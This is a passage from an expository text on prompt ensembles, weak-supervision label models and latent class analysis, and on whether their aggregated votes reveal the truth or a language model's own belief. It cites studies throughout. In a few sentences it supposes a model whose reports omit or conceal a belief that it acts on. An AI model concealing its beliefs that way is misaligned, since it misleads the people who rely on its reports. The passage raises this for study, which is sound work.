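If votes were independent given Y, prompts would fail on the same questions only by chance. Arora and colleagues measured this overlap in errors with the Jaccard index, the number of questions that two prompts both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Two prompts with 60% accuracy and independent errors would have an index of 25%. Across three tasks, the average was 42% for prompts with different solved examples and 40% for prompts with different templates. At 60% accuracy, an index of 41% means that when one prompt is wrong, another is also wrong 58% of the time, compared with 40% under independence.

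The table below covers five tasks, each with two possible answers. Its fourth column shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if every chain had the average accuracy on every question and votes were independent given Y.

| Task | Chains | Average chain | Majority if independent given Y | Observed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 3 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 95.7 |
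| WSC | 3 | 74.7 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | 5 | 64.9 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| RTE | 5 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 5 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 61.3 |

Every observed majority fell short of the prediction, and on BoolQ voting achieved less than a tenth of the predicted gain. So these votes were not independent evidence about the truth. This doesn't prove that they reflected a settled credence, because the votes would also tend to be wrong together if some questions were harder than others, or if every chain distorted the same claim when rewriting it.

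A shared B can fit the results, but it is hard to refute with so few chains. For example, we would see these WSC scores if B were right on 78.5% of questions and each chain returned B 93% of the time. Three chains are too few to show whether accuracy levels off at 78.5%. WSC also has just 104 test questions, so the estimate is rough.

RTE constrains this reading more tightly. If the aggregate only estimates B, and slips are equally likely whether B is right or wrong, the aggregate can't be more accurate than B. The combined score was 75.1%, so B must be right on at least about 75% of the questions. The average chain was right on only 61.4%, so it can have returned B at most 73% of the time. On this reading, GPT-J's opinions on RTE questions were fairly accurate, but it expressed them unreliably. The accuracy scores are also compatible with the chains having used different parts of the evidence,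 which the label model then combined.

On RTE, ten prompts from a public collection averaged 64.6% with T0, a model trained to follow prompts, but their majority vote scored 60.6%. Neither reading in its simplest form explains this drop. Voting would have helped independent voters with that accuracy, and it would also have helped voters who shared a B that was right more than half the time and departed from it symmetrically. The prompts' majority vote can score below their average if they vary more when B is wrong, as in the asymmetric version of the worked example. Weak supervision raised the score to 69.7%, so the ten votes contained useful information that equal weighting did not use.

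Results on questions that depend on recalled facts point more towards a limit shared by the prompts. Arora and colleagues found that AMA helped most when the passage contained the answer and less when the model had to remember it. On Natural Questions, if three chains had succeeded independently and never made the same mistake, choosing the most common answer would have raised accuracy from 19.7% to about 22.8%, even with ties broken at random. Instead, accuracy fell to 19.6%. This is what we would expect if the model either knows a fact or doesn't, although votes on free-text answers can also split over different phrasings of one answer. Rewording the prompt still helped with recall. A prompt that had the model write down relevant background before answering raised accuracy on WebQuestions from 29.1% to 44.2%.

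### Combining wordings on newer models

Researchers still treat prompts as noisy labelers. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, describes each prompt or model this way. Evidence from 2026 shows that combining wordings can still raise accuracy, but the gains are modest for the stronger models.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, gave ten models four prompts each and compared the prompts' average accuracy with the accuracy of their combined vote. The models had to decide whether a text argued for or against a thesis. The Args.me dataset has only those two options, and the other dataset, UKP, adds "no argument".

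| Model | UKP, average prompt | UKP, vote | Args.me, average prompt | Args.me, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 3B | 53.5 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations of model and dataset showed a gain. The exception was the smallest Llama model on Args.me, which scored below chance. The model's rating of its own certainty broke tied votes, but breaking them at random worked almost as well.

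GPT-5.2 gained only half a point on Args.me. If four votes were each right 91.9% of the time and independent given Y, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The model must therefore make largely the same mistakes across prompts.

Some of the gains in this study may have little to do with wording. Two of the four prompts asked for a single letter instead of a word, and these did worse on average, which lowered the baseline for the vote. The models also ran at a temperature that made their replies partly random, and voting averages out that randomness too. Liu also found a wide spread between prompts. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the question-sorting task ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across 20 wordings, with a mean of 71.8%. The rise of about 9% from voting would at most bring the typical prompt roughly level with the best one.

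Repeating the same prompt may achieve much less. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports no significant gain in accuracy from using seven calls instead of one, in tests of three GPT variants and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with a scoring prompt from Khan Academy. Fleiss' kappa across repeated calls was at least 0.886, so there were few disagreements to resolve by voting.

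A vote across different wordings has more disagreement to resolve than a vote across repeated samples of one wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two wordings differed in correctness more often than two samples of one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for two wordings and 6.6% for two samples.

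More disagreement doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. Faghih and colleagues' larger experiment covered about 20 models on each of six benchmarks. They looked for questions where the result for the benchmark's own wording differed from the result for most other wordings. For the median model, this happened on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It happened in both directions, and when the original wording succeeded but most others failed, a vote could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Faghih and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of votes, so the net effect of voting is unknown.

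Their results do limit how much a vote could gain, because voting can help only on questions that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. For the median model, these made up 55% of TruthfulQA, 37% of MMLU, and between 20% and 24% of each of three other benchmarks, two on mathematics and one on using software tools. If each wording had an independent 70% chance of success on every question, seven wordings would give mixed results on 92% of questions. Real questions divide much more sharply into ones a model reliably gets right and ones it reliably gets wrong.

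Larger gains are possible when the prompts do different jobs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, an ensemble raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. Five of its twelve calls repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a specialized one, such as a check on how the proof applies theorems. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. The gain is evidence that varied checks can find more errors in proofs, but unlike AMA, this method used human grades to choose the prompts and the voting rule. An automated search refined both on 200 graded proofs, and the researchers chose the final version on another 400.

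## Prompts that ask about clues instead of the label

The prompt chains in Ask Me Anything all asked for the label in some form. In the same year, Smith and colleagues tried prompts that ask about clues to the label, and had a person decide what each clue implies about it. The combined answer can be more accurate than any answer the model would give if asked for the label directly, so it is hard to interpret as the model's belief.

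### From a clue to a vote

Suppose an expert wants to filter spam out of the comments on a video site. In Smith and colleagues' method, the expert browses unlabeled comments, notices that a lot of spam tells people to click or subscribe, and writes the prompt "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" rather than "Is the following comment spam?" A *label map* then converts the reply into a vote. "Yes" becomes a vote for spam, and any other reply becomes an abstention, because a comment that asks for nothing may or may not be spam. Another prompt asks whether the comment talks about a song, and "yes" becomes a vote for "not spam".

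As in ordinary weak supervision, a label model then weighs the votes, and a separate, smaller classifier learns from the resulting probabilities. Smith and colleagues name Snorkel as the system that weighs the votes, but their experiments used FlyingSquid, which applies the triplet formula from the worked example. The expert also has a *development set* of dozens to hundreds of hand-labeled comments for checking prompts and tuning settings.

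A vote can be useful even if the model's reply is false. One prompt asks whether a comment contains the words "check out", and Smith and colleagues compared the model's replies with a text search for variations of the phrase. Everything the search flagged was spam, but it found only 45% of the spam. The model found 58%, and 76% of what it flagged was spam. It said "yes" to "Please look at my channel", which doesn't contain the phrase but is spam, so a false reply became a correct vote. It also said "yes" to "This Song is AWESOME!!!!", which doesn't contain the phrase and isn't spam. Someone studying the model's beliefs would count both replies as errors, while someone who wants spam labels would count only the second.

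### What the clues added

Smith and colleagues used three datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision that supplies labeling rules written as code. Two are for detecting spam, one in YouTube comments and the other in text messages. The third, Spouse, is for identifying passages that say two people are married. Smith and colleagues translated the rules into yes/no prompts, 10 for the YouTube comments, 73 for the text messages and 9 for Spouse. They tested T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as prompts, and three of the smaller GPT-3 models.

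The table shows results for T0++. The YouTube scores are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that belong to the class with the share of the class that is flagged.

| Dataset | Direct answers | Classifier trained on direct answers | Classifier trained on clue votes | Classifier trained on hand-coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 55.6 | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
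| Text messages | 34.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Spouse | 63.0 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

Smith and colleagues report that asking about clues beat asking directly for the label by an average of 20.2 points and reduced errors by 19.5% relative to zero-shot prompting, in which the model sees no solved examples. They don't say which model or models either figure covers. Comparing the two classifiers in their detailed results gives an average gain of 21.1 points for T0++ and 11.6 across all four models.

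Only the YouTube result is clear evidence that asking about clues helps. On text messages, the final score was 58 points above the direct answers, but 49 of those points came from training a classifier on the direct answers, without any clues. On Spouse, clues appear to add 21 points because the baseline, a classifier trained on the direct answers, did badly, and its results varied widely between training runs. The direct answers themselves scored as well as the clues.

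With T0++, the clue prompts also beat the hand-coded rules by an average of 7.1 points. This advantage comes entirely from the Spouse dataset, since the hand-coded rules did slightly better on both spam datasets.

Clues helped the GPT-3 models less, raising their YouTube scores by 24.9, 6.6 and 1.2 points but lowering all three Spouse scores. Some prompts got the same reply for every item, so a label map couldn't extract any information from those replies. The results also depend on correcting for each prompt's general bias towards one answer, which Smith and colleagues estimated by running the prompt on empty inputs such as "N/A". Without this correction, T0++'s clue score on Spouse drops from 62.9 to 44.9.

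Smith and colleagues describe the prompts' mistakes as only weakly correlated and suggest that the model applies different heuristics to different prompts. Part of the low correlation follows from the design. Each prompt can vote for only one label, so a spam prompt and a "not spam" prompt can never be wrong about the same comment. Of the 45 pairs of YouTube prompts, 25 are of this kind. Comparing models is more informative because they all used the same label maps. With T0++, the prompts' votes differed more and shared fewer errors than with the GPT-3 models, which fits T0++'s better scores.

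### Whose conclusion is it?

In Smith and colleagues' method, the language model is like a parent describing a child's symptoms over the telephone, and the expert is like the doctor who makes the diagnosis. The parent reports that the rash started on the face and that there are white spots inside the cheeks, and the doctor concludes that the child has measles. The diagnosis depends on what the parent saw, but it isn't the parent's opinion, since the parent may have no idea what the spots mean.

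Changing the label map while holding the model's replies fixed shows how much the expert contributes. Smith and colleagues count a comment of fewer than five words as a vote for "not spam". A second expert on the same site might think that such comments are usually spam and reverse the vote. Some of the final labels would then change, even though the model's replies and beliefs stayed the same. An estimate of B, the model's own answer, shouldn't depend on which expert wrote the map.

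The label map also affects whether voters beat chance, an assumption that the votes alone can't confirm. Whether it holds here depends largely on whether the expert has matched each "yes" to the right label.

The text-message prompts are an extreme case. All 73 ask whether the message contains certain words, such as "free ringtones" or "urgent prize". An ordinary text search can answer these questions, and the classifier trained on the original searches scored 92.4, compared with 91.8 for T0++. The search results are not evidence that the search function believes a message is spam, and T0++'s replies to the same questions are no better evidence that T0++ believes it.

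The YouTube scores also fit poorly with the worked example, where an aggregate can't be more accurate than B if errors are symmetric. If we count the classifier as the last step of aggregation, B would have to be right on at least 92% of the comments. But the direct question scored 55.6%, barely above the 52.8% for giving every comment the same label. To score that low, it would have to return B only 57% of the time, and it would be strange to call B the model's own answer if asking the model for it so often returns something else.

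This calculation relies on the direct question being fair, which it may not have been. Smith and colleagues used one direct wording per dataset for T0++ and describe such prompts as often underconstrained. By contrast, they chose the prompt for each clue after trying the model on unlabeled examples. Wording can matter a lot, as the gains from rewording in Ask Me Anything showed.

"Spam" is also a vague word. T0++ may not count a request for subscribers as spam, so its "no" could reflect a different definition rather than a mistake about the comment. The label map would then supply the dataset's definition. The Spouse result fits this explanation, because "married" needs no special definition and the direct question did as well as the clues.

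### Could the belief be tacit?

Smith and colleagues write that models "know more than they realize", meaning that a model can do many tasks relevant to the label without knowing how to combine the results. Someone who wants to keep the belief reading could say that the model tacitly believes the comment is spam.

People plausibly have many beliefs of this kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. You had probably never considered this, but you would agree as soon as someone mentioned it, and it follows easily from things you already believe.

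T0++ does badly on the first of these conditions, at least on the YouTube dataset. When Smith and colleagues asked it directly whether each comment was spam, it did barely better than giving the same answer every time. On Spouse, its direct answers were as good as the aggregate, so it is much more plausible that it believed the conclusion there.

The second condition requires the model to believe the link from clue to label, as well as the clue. Smith and colleagues didn't test whether T0++ believes that most comments asking the reader to do something are spam. Some of the experts' links would also be odd things to believe. On Spouse, answering "yes" to "Are these two people family members?" counts as a vote against the two being married. This made sense for the original code, which looked for words such as "sister" and "uncle" between the two names. But spouses are family members, so a model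 that understands the question has no reason to accept the link.

Even on a *dispositional* account of belief, T0++ doesn't necessarily believe that a comment is spam just because it might well agree if someone explained the rule. On this account, believing something means being disposed to speak and act as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists some of the relevant dispositions, including a readiness to accept a conclusion once someone shows that the belief implies it. In its account, this readiness is part of believing the premise. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry and would accept a theorem after seeing the proof doesn't necessarily believe the theorem yet.

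In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) favors a broader dispositional view and quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of believing that ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells themselves and others so without hesitation, and agrees when others say so. A skater who agrees that the ice is dark and wet, then strides out onto it, has noticed the clues but lacks the dispositions that make up the belief.

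The dispositions can also be mixed. Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not. He argues that their belief state is "in-between", so it's not quite right to say either that they believe in this equality or that they don't. T0++ could be in such a state about whether a comment is spam. If so, a label model's 99% probability of "spam" would describe that state poorly, however accurate it was about the comment.

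Actions could also reveal a belief that a direct answer misses. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's formulation, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. A model that called a comment harmless but blocked it when put in charge of the filter would have a claim to believe that it was spam. Smith and colleagues recorded only replies. (A later section covers tests of whether a model's report omits something that it acts on.)

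The best version of the reply relies on *fragmented* belief, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes. On this theory, a mind stores beliefs in separate compartments, so a change in one need not affect the others, even if they are logically related. T0++ might store the clue in one compartment and the link in another, and fail to connect them.

To test this, an experimenter could ask the model about the clues, show it its own replies, and then ask whether the comment is spam, once with the expert's rules and once without them. If the model reached the right label without the rules, it would have supplied the link and drawn the inference itself, and it would be reasonable to call the result a disposition to believe. If it succeeded only with the rules, the link would have come from the expert. Smith and colleagues instead added the direct question to the clue prompts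 as one more vote. This changed T0++'s average F1 score by only 0.2 points, which doesn't show whether the model could have drawn the inference.

Some models can propose links themselves. In *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), code-writing models such as Codex write the labeling rules. If one model both proposed the rules and answered the clue questions, much less of the aggregate would come from outside the model, and the case for tacit belief would be stronger. That case would be weaker if the model saw true labels when it wrote the rules. The prompt in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) has a model derive rules from sentences with their true labels, so those rules can contain information that the model didn't have before.

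A model may fail to draw the right conclusion even when it has every premise. In *Employing Label Models on ChatGPT Answers Improves Legal Text Entailment Performance*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) had ChatGPT reason step by step about whether a statement followed from given articles of law. Under one article, a right to cancel a contract lapses if the holder negligently makes it impossible to return the goods, unless the holder didn't know of the right. The statement was that the right lapses even if the holder didn't know of it. ChatGPT restated the rule and its exception correctly, then concluded that the statement followed. In 21 of its 32 mistakes, the premises were correct and the conclusion was wrong. ChatGPT is now an old system too, but the example shows why we can't assume that a model believes whatever follows from its other answers.

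### Repeated answers and similar items

Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiment did not need an expert to link clues to labels. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt ten times, at a temperature that let the answers vary, and combined the ten answers with label models. The best result was 76.15%, compared with 70.64% for a single answer at temperature zero. These percentages imply a test set of 109 questions, so the difference is six questions. The 76.15% was also the best of many combinations of temperature and label model, all scored on the test set, and some single runs matched it. Across all ten temperatures, single runs averaged 70.9%, and the best label model averaged 73.9%.

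Every vote here is ChatGPT's answer to the researchers' question, and the prompt otherwise contains only the legal text. The researchers used the true labels only to choose the best settings. So the aggregate can reasonably count as an estimate of the answer ChatGPT leans toward under this prompt. It isn't yet B, which would have to hold under other wordings. The modest gain is about what we would expect from averaging out random variation around a shared answer.

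*Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gets additional votes from the model's answers on similar items. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a contract clause contains audit rights, but "yes" for nine of the ten most similar clauses. Embroid treats the model's answers on these neighbors as evidence that it made a mistake on the original clause. It finds the neighbors with *embedding models*, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. Each embedding model produces its own set of neighbors and supplies one vote, based on whether "yes" is more common among them than in the dataset as a whole. The triplet method then combines these votes with the original answer.

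Neighbors can get past the limit on rewordings because each similar item has its own B. If eleven neighbors share the original item's true label, and the model has an independent 80% chance of being right on each, the majority answer is right 98.8% of the time. Real errors are probably less independent, since a model that misreads one clause will often misread similar ones.

Guha and colleagues report gains from Embroid for all five models in their main comparison. F1 rose by an average of 7.3 points for GPT-JT on 95 classification tasks and by 4.9 points for GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks. Embroid with one prompt did about as well as Ask Me Anything's method with three. The scores for Embroid and Ask Me Anything were 75.1 and 74.6 with GPT-JT, and 83.9 and 84.7 with GPT-3.5.

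Embroid's outside information is the judgment of which items are alike. Its theoretical analysis requires that nearby items tend to share a true label, and whether they do depends on the embeddings and the task, not on the language model's answers. With GPT-JT, embedding models trained on legal texts beat general-purpose ones on 77% of the law tasks. Switching between them changed the final labels, although GPT-JT's own answers stayed the same.

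## What votes alone reveal about the truth

Ask Me Anything, clue prompts and Embroid each relied on something besides the votes, such as an assumption that prompts do better than chance or an expert's rules about clues. Without such help, we can't infer from the votes how often the true answer is "yes". Medical statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, because they often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no reliable one to check them against.

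### Three hearing tests

In medicine, Dawid and Skene's label model is called *latent class analysis*. The tests are the voters, and each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, usually labeled "diseased" and "healthy". A test's *sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. The simplest version assumes that test results are conditionally independent given the patient's class.

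Statisticians usually get the estimates from an iterative algorithm, which makes it hard to see where they come from. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived exact formulas for three tests. Write p₁ for the share of patients who test positive on test 1, c₁₂ for the covariance between tests 1 and 2, and ρ for the estimated prevalence, the share of patients in the "diseased" class. The estimated sensitivity of test 1 is

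p₁ + √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃) · √((1 − ρ)/ρ).

A useless test would flag diseased patients as often as anyone else, so its sensitivity would be p₁. Everything the formula adds to p₁ comes from the test's agreement with the other tests. (The first square root is the three-voter formula from the worked example, with covariances in place of average products.) If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the formula overestimates the accuracy of both.

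The formula for ρ depends only on how the association among all three tests compares with the associations between pairs. The share of patients who test positive has no direct effect on ρ. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

In a study of 666 people who had taken three hearing tests and whose hearing had also been measured reliably, latent class analysis estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42%. It also overestimated the tests' sensitivities, at 84%, 76% and 90% instead of 66%, 63% and 75%. For the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, the fitted model gave a 99.2% probability of impairment, but only 63.3% were impaired.

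Checking the model's fit to the data would not have exposed the problem. Three yes/no tests can produce eight patterns of results, so the shares of the patterns supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity). Here it reproduces all eight counts, but its conclusions about people's hearing are badly wrong.

Pepe and Janes cautioned in 2005 against using the method in practice because the estimates have no basis without conditional independence. In the version published in 2007, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, they instead call for a careful justification of the assumptions, based partly on a clear clinical definition of the disease and on the biology behind the test results.

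### What the tests share

The model can be extended to allow for dependence between tests, but the estimates can still be biased if it assumes the wrong form of dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed this in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, and also showed that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish the right form from a wrong one. *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that making this distinction is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

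In the hearing data, for example, a prevalence of 54% with independent errors and a prevalence of 42% with shared errors both account for the same eight counts. The latent class is whatever hidden division of the patients explains the agreement between the tests, given the form of dependence the statistician assumes, and equating it with disease requires a further assumption.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the latent class from the true class and explains why the fitted error rates tend to be too low. Suppose the test results depend on the true class only through the latent class. Some truly healthy patients will be in the "healthy" latent class, where the test rarely comes back positive, and others will be in the "diseased" latent class, where it comes back positive much more often. The real false-positive rate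 is an average over both groups, so it can't be lower than the rate in the "healthy" latent class, which is the model's estimate. The same argument applies to missed cases, and it explains why prompts in the worked example matched B 90% of the time but Y only 74% of the time.

A prompt ensemble closely resembles a survey that asks people the same thing in several ways. In *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) used three wordings to ask University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, then looked up their real grades. Of the 954 graduates in the analysis, 60% had received at least one D or F. The table shows how many graduates admitted to a bad grade, and how many of those who had one failed to report it, both as estimated by the fitted model and as calculated from the university's records.

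| Question | Reported a bad grade (%) | Missed, fitted model (%) | Missed, records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any D or F? | 45.5 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| Any unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 25.4 | 45.1 | 59.0 |
| Worst grade at the university? | 46.2 | 1.2 | 25.0 |

About a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade left it out when answering the first question, and about a quarter did so for the third. The fitted model put these figures at 1% to 2%, presumably because mostly the same people left it out both times, and the model treated their consistent answers as correct. Its error rates imply that 45% of the graduates had a bad grade, well short of the true 60%. (Kreuter and colleagues give the model's estimate as 55%, but that doesn't fit their own error rates and appears to be the size of the other class.)

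The latent class here also may not be what the graduates believed, because someone who remembers a D and is embarrassed about it will give the same three answers as someone who has forgotten it.

Still, the analysis correctly identified the second question, which Kreuter and colleagues had deliberately made vague, as the worst of the three. Votes can therefore help identify a wording that departs from the others, even if the answer the others share is often false.

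### Every prevalence fits

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, asked what we can learn from language models' votes without assuming independence. Suppose several models each label many comments as toxic or not, under several prompts. The votes on one comment form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The comment's true label is Y (X* in their notation), and the aim is to estimate the prevalence θ, the share of comments that are truly toxic. Given the true label, the errors may depend on each other in any way.

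Let p(u) be the share of all comments that receive a particular pattern of votes u. Let q₁(u) be the share among toxic comments and q₀(u) the share among harmless ones. Since every comment is either toxic or harmless,

p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u).

Statisticians call this a *two-component mixture*. We observe p, but not θ, q₀ or q₁. The proof that the votes can't reveal θ takes two lines:

1. Choose any θ from 0 to 1, and let q₀ and q₁ both equal p.
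2. The right-hand side is then (1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u) = p(u), so the mixture matches the observed votes exactly.

The same votes could therefore occur whether none of the comments are toxic or all of them are. The proof uses a solution in which the models vote the same way on toxic and harmless comments. That would be odd for competent models, but the votes alone can't rule it out.

Collecting more votes doesn't help. Suppose a method always returns an interval and guarantees that the interval contains θ at least 95% of the time, however the errors depend on each other. Chen and colleagues prove that the method must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, regardless of the number of comments.

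Assuming that toxic comments draw at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't rule out the solution in the proof, where the two draw equally many. Requiring strictly more votes for toxic comments doesn't help much, because the difference could be tiny, and any prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 would still fit.

To narrow the range, we have to make an assumption about the size of the difference. Suppose five prompts produce 1.5 "toxic" votes per comment on average. If toxic comments average at least 2 votes and harmless ones at most 1, then θ must be between 12.5% and 75%. Unless there is independent support for such an assumption, Chen and colleagues would use it only to test how sensitive a conclusion is to it.

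The three-voter formula can recover exact accuracies from votes because it assumes conditional independence, which rules out the proof's solution, where both classes vote alike. If the classes voted alike and votes were independent within each class, voters would agree no more often than chance. Real voters agree more often than that, so the classes must differ if independence holds. If it doesn't hold, the extra agreement could come from correlated votes within each class.

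### What labeled examples add

A sample of labeled comments can replace the assumption. Choose a score w between 0 and 1 that depends only on the votes, such as the share of "toxic" votes, and write w̄ for its average over all comments. Suppose the labeled sample shows that the score averages at least a on toxic comments and at most 1 − b on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues show that

max{0, (w̄ + b − 1)/b} ≤ θ ≤ min{1, w̄/a}.

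For example, let w̄ = 0.30, a = 0.8 and b = 0.9. Toxic comments contribute at least 0.8θ to the average, and this can't exceed 0.30, so θ is at most 0.375. Toxic comments also contribute at most θ, and harmless ones at most 0.1(1 − θ). These two maximums must add up to at least 0.30, so θ is at least 0.22. If 0.8 and 0.9 were the exact averages instead of minimums, θ would be 0.286.

The full distribution of votes can narrow the bounds further. Chen and colleagues simulated five prompts with a true prevalence of 65% and set a and b to 0.7. The average score alone gave bounds of 38.3% and 81.2%, and the number of items with each vote count narrowed them to 47.9% and 78.4%. This ruled out a prevalence of 81.2%, at which the true items would have needed every "yes" vote to reach their required average. Because 88% of all items had at least one "yes" vote, some of those votes would have had to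 go to false items.

All of these bounds require the labeled examples to resemble the rest, so that a and b carry over. But the number of labels can be small. In a follow-up by Dodd and Albert, described by the National Institutes of Health, a reference test on a small percentage of cases was enough to make the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

### Keeping track of which model voted

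Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 responses that experts had labeled, 65% of them as toxic. The voters were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all now long out of date. GPT-4 correctly identified 79.5% of the toxic responses, GPT-4 Turbo 66.2% and Claude-2 only 34.5%. Each model correctly labeled between 84% and 88% of the harmless responses.

| Votes used | Lower bound on prevalence (%) | Upper bound (%) |
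|---|---|---|
| Number of "toxic" votes, without names | 34.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude-2 alone | 15.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 39.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 49.7 | 70.7 |
| All three, with names | 49.7 | 70.7 |

Counting the "toxic" votes ignores which model cast each one. On 25% of the responses, both GPT models voted "toxic" and Claude-2 did not, while on 1%, only GPT-4 did not. The count is two in both cases. Using only the count, without identifying the models, nearly doubled the width of the bounds, from 20.9 to 38.3 points. When the models were identified, GPT-4's votes alone gave bounds as narrow as those from all three models.

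These bounds use error rates measured on the same responses. When Chen and colleagues allowed for sampling error in those rates, the range with names widened to between 46.8% and 74.4%. For another 28,194 responses, they had only the counts and could conclude only that at least 55.4% were toxic.

When one model answers under several prompts, counting the votes loses no information if the prompts are interchangeable. If some prompts are known to be more reliable, Chen and colleagues advise recording which prompt produced each vote. Liu's 20 wordings were not interchangeable, since their accuracy varied widely.

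### From prevalence to a single answer

The proof concerns the share of items whose true label is "yes". The votes alone also don't determine the answer to a particular question, which is what someone who runs a prompt ensemble usually wants. In the proof's solution, a comment that every voter calls toxic is no more likely to be toxic than one that every voter calls non-toxic. More generally, we could assign any probability of toxicity to each pattern of votes and still reproduce the observed votes.

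In the worked example, the model was right on 80% of the questions. If it had been right on 50% or 20%, the prompts would have agreed just as often, and each pattern of votes would have been just as common. But a unanimous "yes" would have been good evidence for "yes" only at 80%. At 50% it would have been no evidence either way, and at 20% it would have been good evidence for "no".

Calibration can limit the proportion of errors in a group of items without showing which items are wrong. In the numerical example above, the majority flags 30% of comments as toxic. Let the score be 1 for those comments and 0 for the rest. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, at least 74% of the flagged comments must be toxic, and at most 11% of the others can be.

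As in the worked example, the independence formula can give wrong probabilities even with correct error rates. With the sensitivities and specificities from the toxicity data, it gives a 99% probability that a response is toxic if all three models flag it, and 12% if none do. According to the expert labels, the correct figures are 92% and 27%. The formula's estimates were overconfident in both cases, even though the votes came from three different models.

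To estimate Y from votes, a researcher needs either labels or an assumption that the votes can't confirm. Whether the same is true of B depends on how we define it. If B is the answer the model gives under most wordings in a specified range, a random sample of those wordings estimates B without labels, just as a poll estimates what most voters would say. But if B is a belief supposedly behind the replies, it is another hidden variable, and the proof applies to it too. A model that always concealed a belief could cast the same votes as one that didn't have it, much like the embarrassed and forgetful graduates.

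### When independence is a fair approximation

A defender of label models could reply that no statistical assumption is exactly true, and that independence is sometimes close enough. Independence is most plausible when the voters go wrong for different reasons. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of the bacterial infection brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, repeats the advice to choose tests that measure different physiological responses. Its own tests were not independent, so the researchers added terms for dependence. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) points out that even quite different tests can be dependent if severe cases are easier for all of them to detect. Prompts can be dependent in the same way if some questions are harder for all of them.

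That paper also simulated four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture. When the tests were independent, the simple latent class model gave approximately unbiased estimates. When the blood tests shared errors, some of its estimates were biased. It still did much better than treating the imperfect culture as a perfect reference, which understated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. Benchmark answer keys can also contain errors, so scoring prompts against one is not always better than using a label model that wrongly assumes independence.

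Assuming independence can also be good enough for choosing labels even if it gives the wrong probabilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined the votes of six language models on three tasks. Weighted votes that assumed independence reached 82%, 72% and 61% accuracy, while a model that let the dependence between votes vary with the true label reached 90%, 79% and 68%. The better model also treated the true labels as hidden, but it assumed a mathematical form for the dependence that could not be confirmed from the votes alone.

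Independence is more plausible for some combinations of language models than for others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of a leading commercial model and those of a smaller open one, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different companies. The three-voter formula needs every pair to be independent given the truth, so one pair with nearly uncorrelated errors is not enough. A single model's answers to different prompts reflect the same training data and misconceptions, and in *Ask Me Anything* the prompts often failed on the same questions.

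## Agreement on wrong answers

The true label Y and a model's own answer B differ only when the model is wrong, so its mistakes are the natural place to look for B. But giving the same false answer every time doesn't prove that a model believes it, because a model can repeat an answer it is about to change, and separate models often make the same mistake.

### How often two wrong answers coincide

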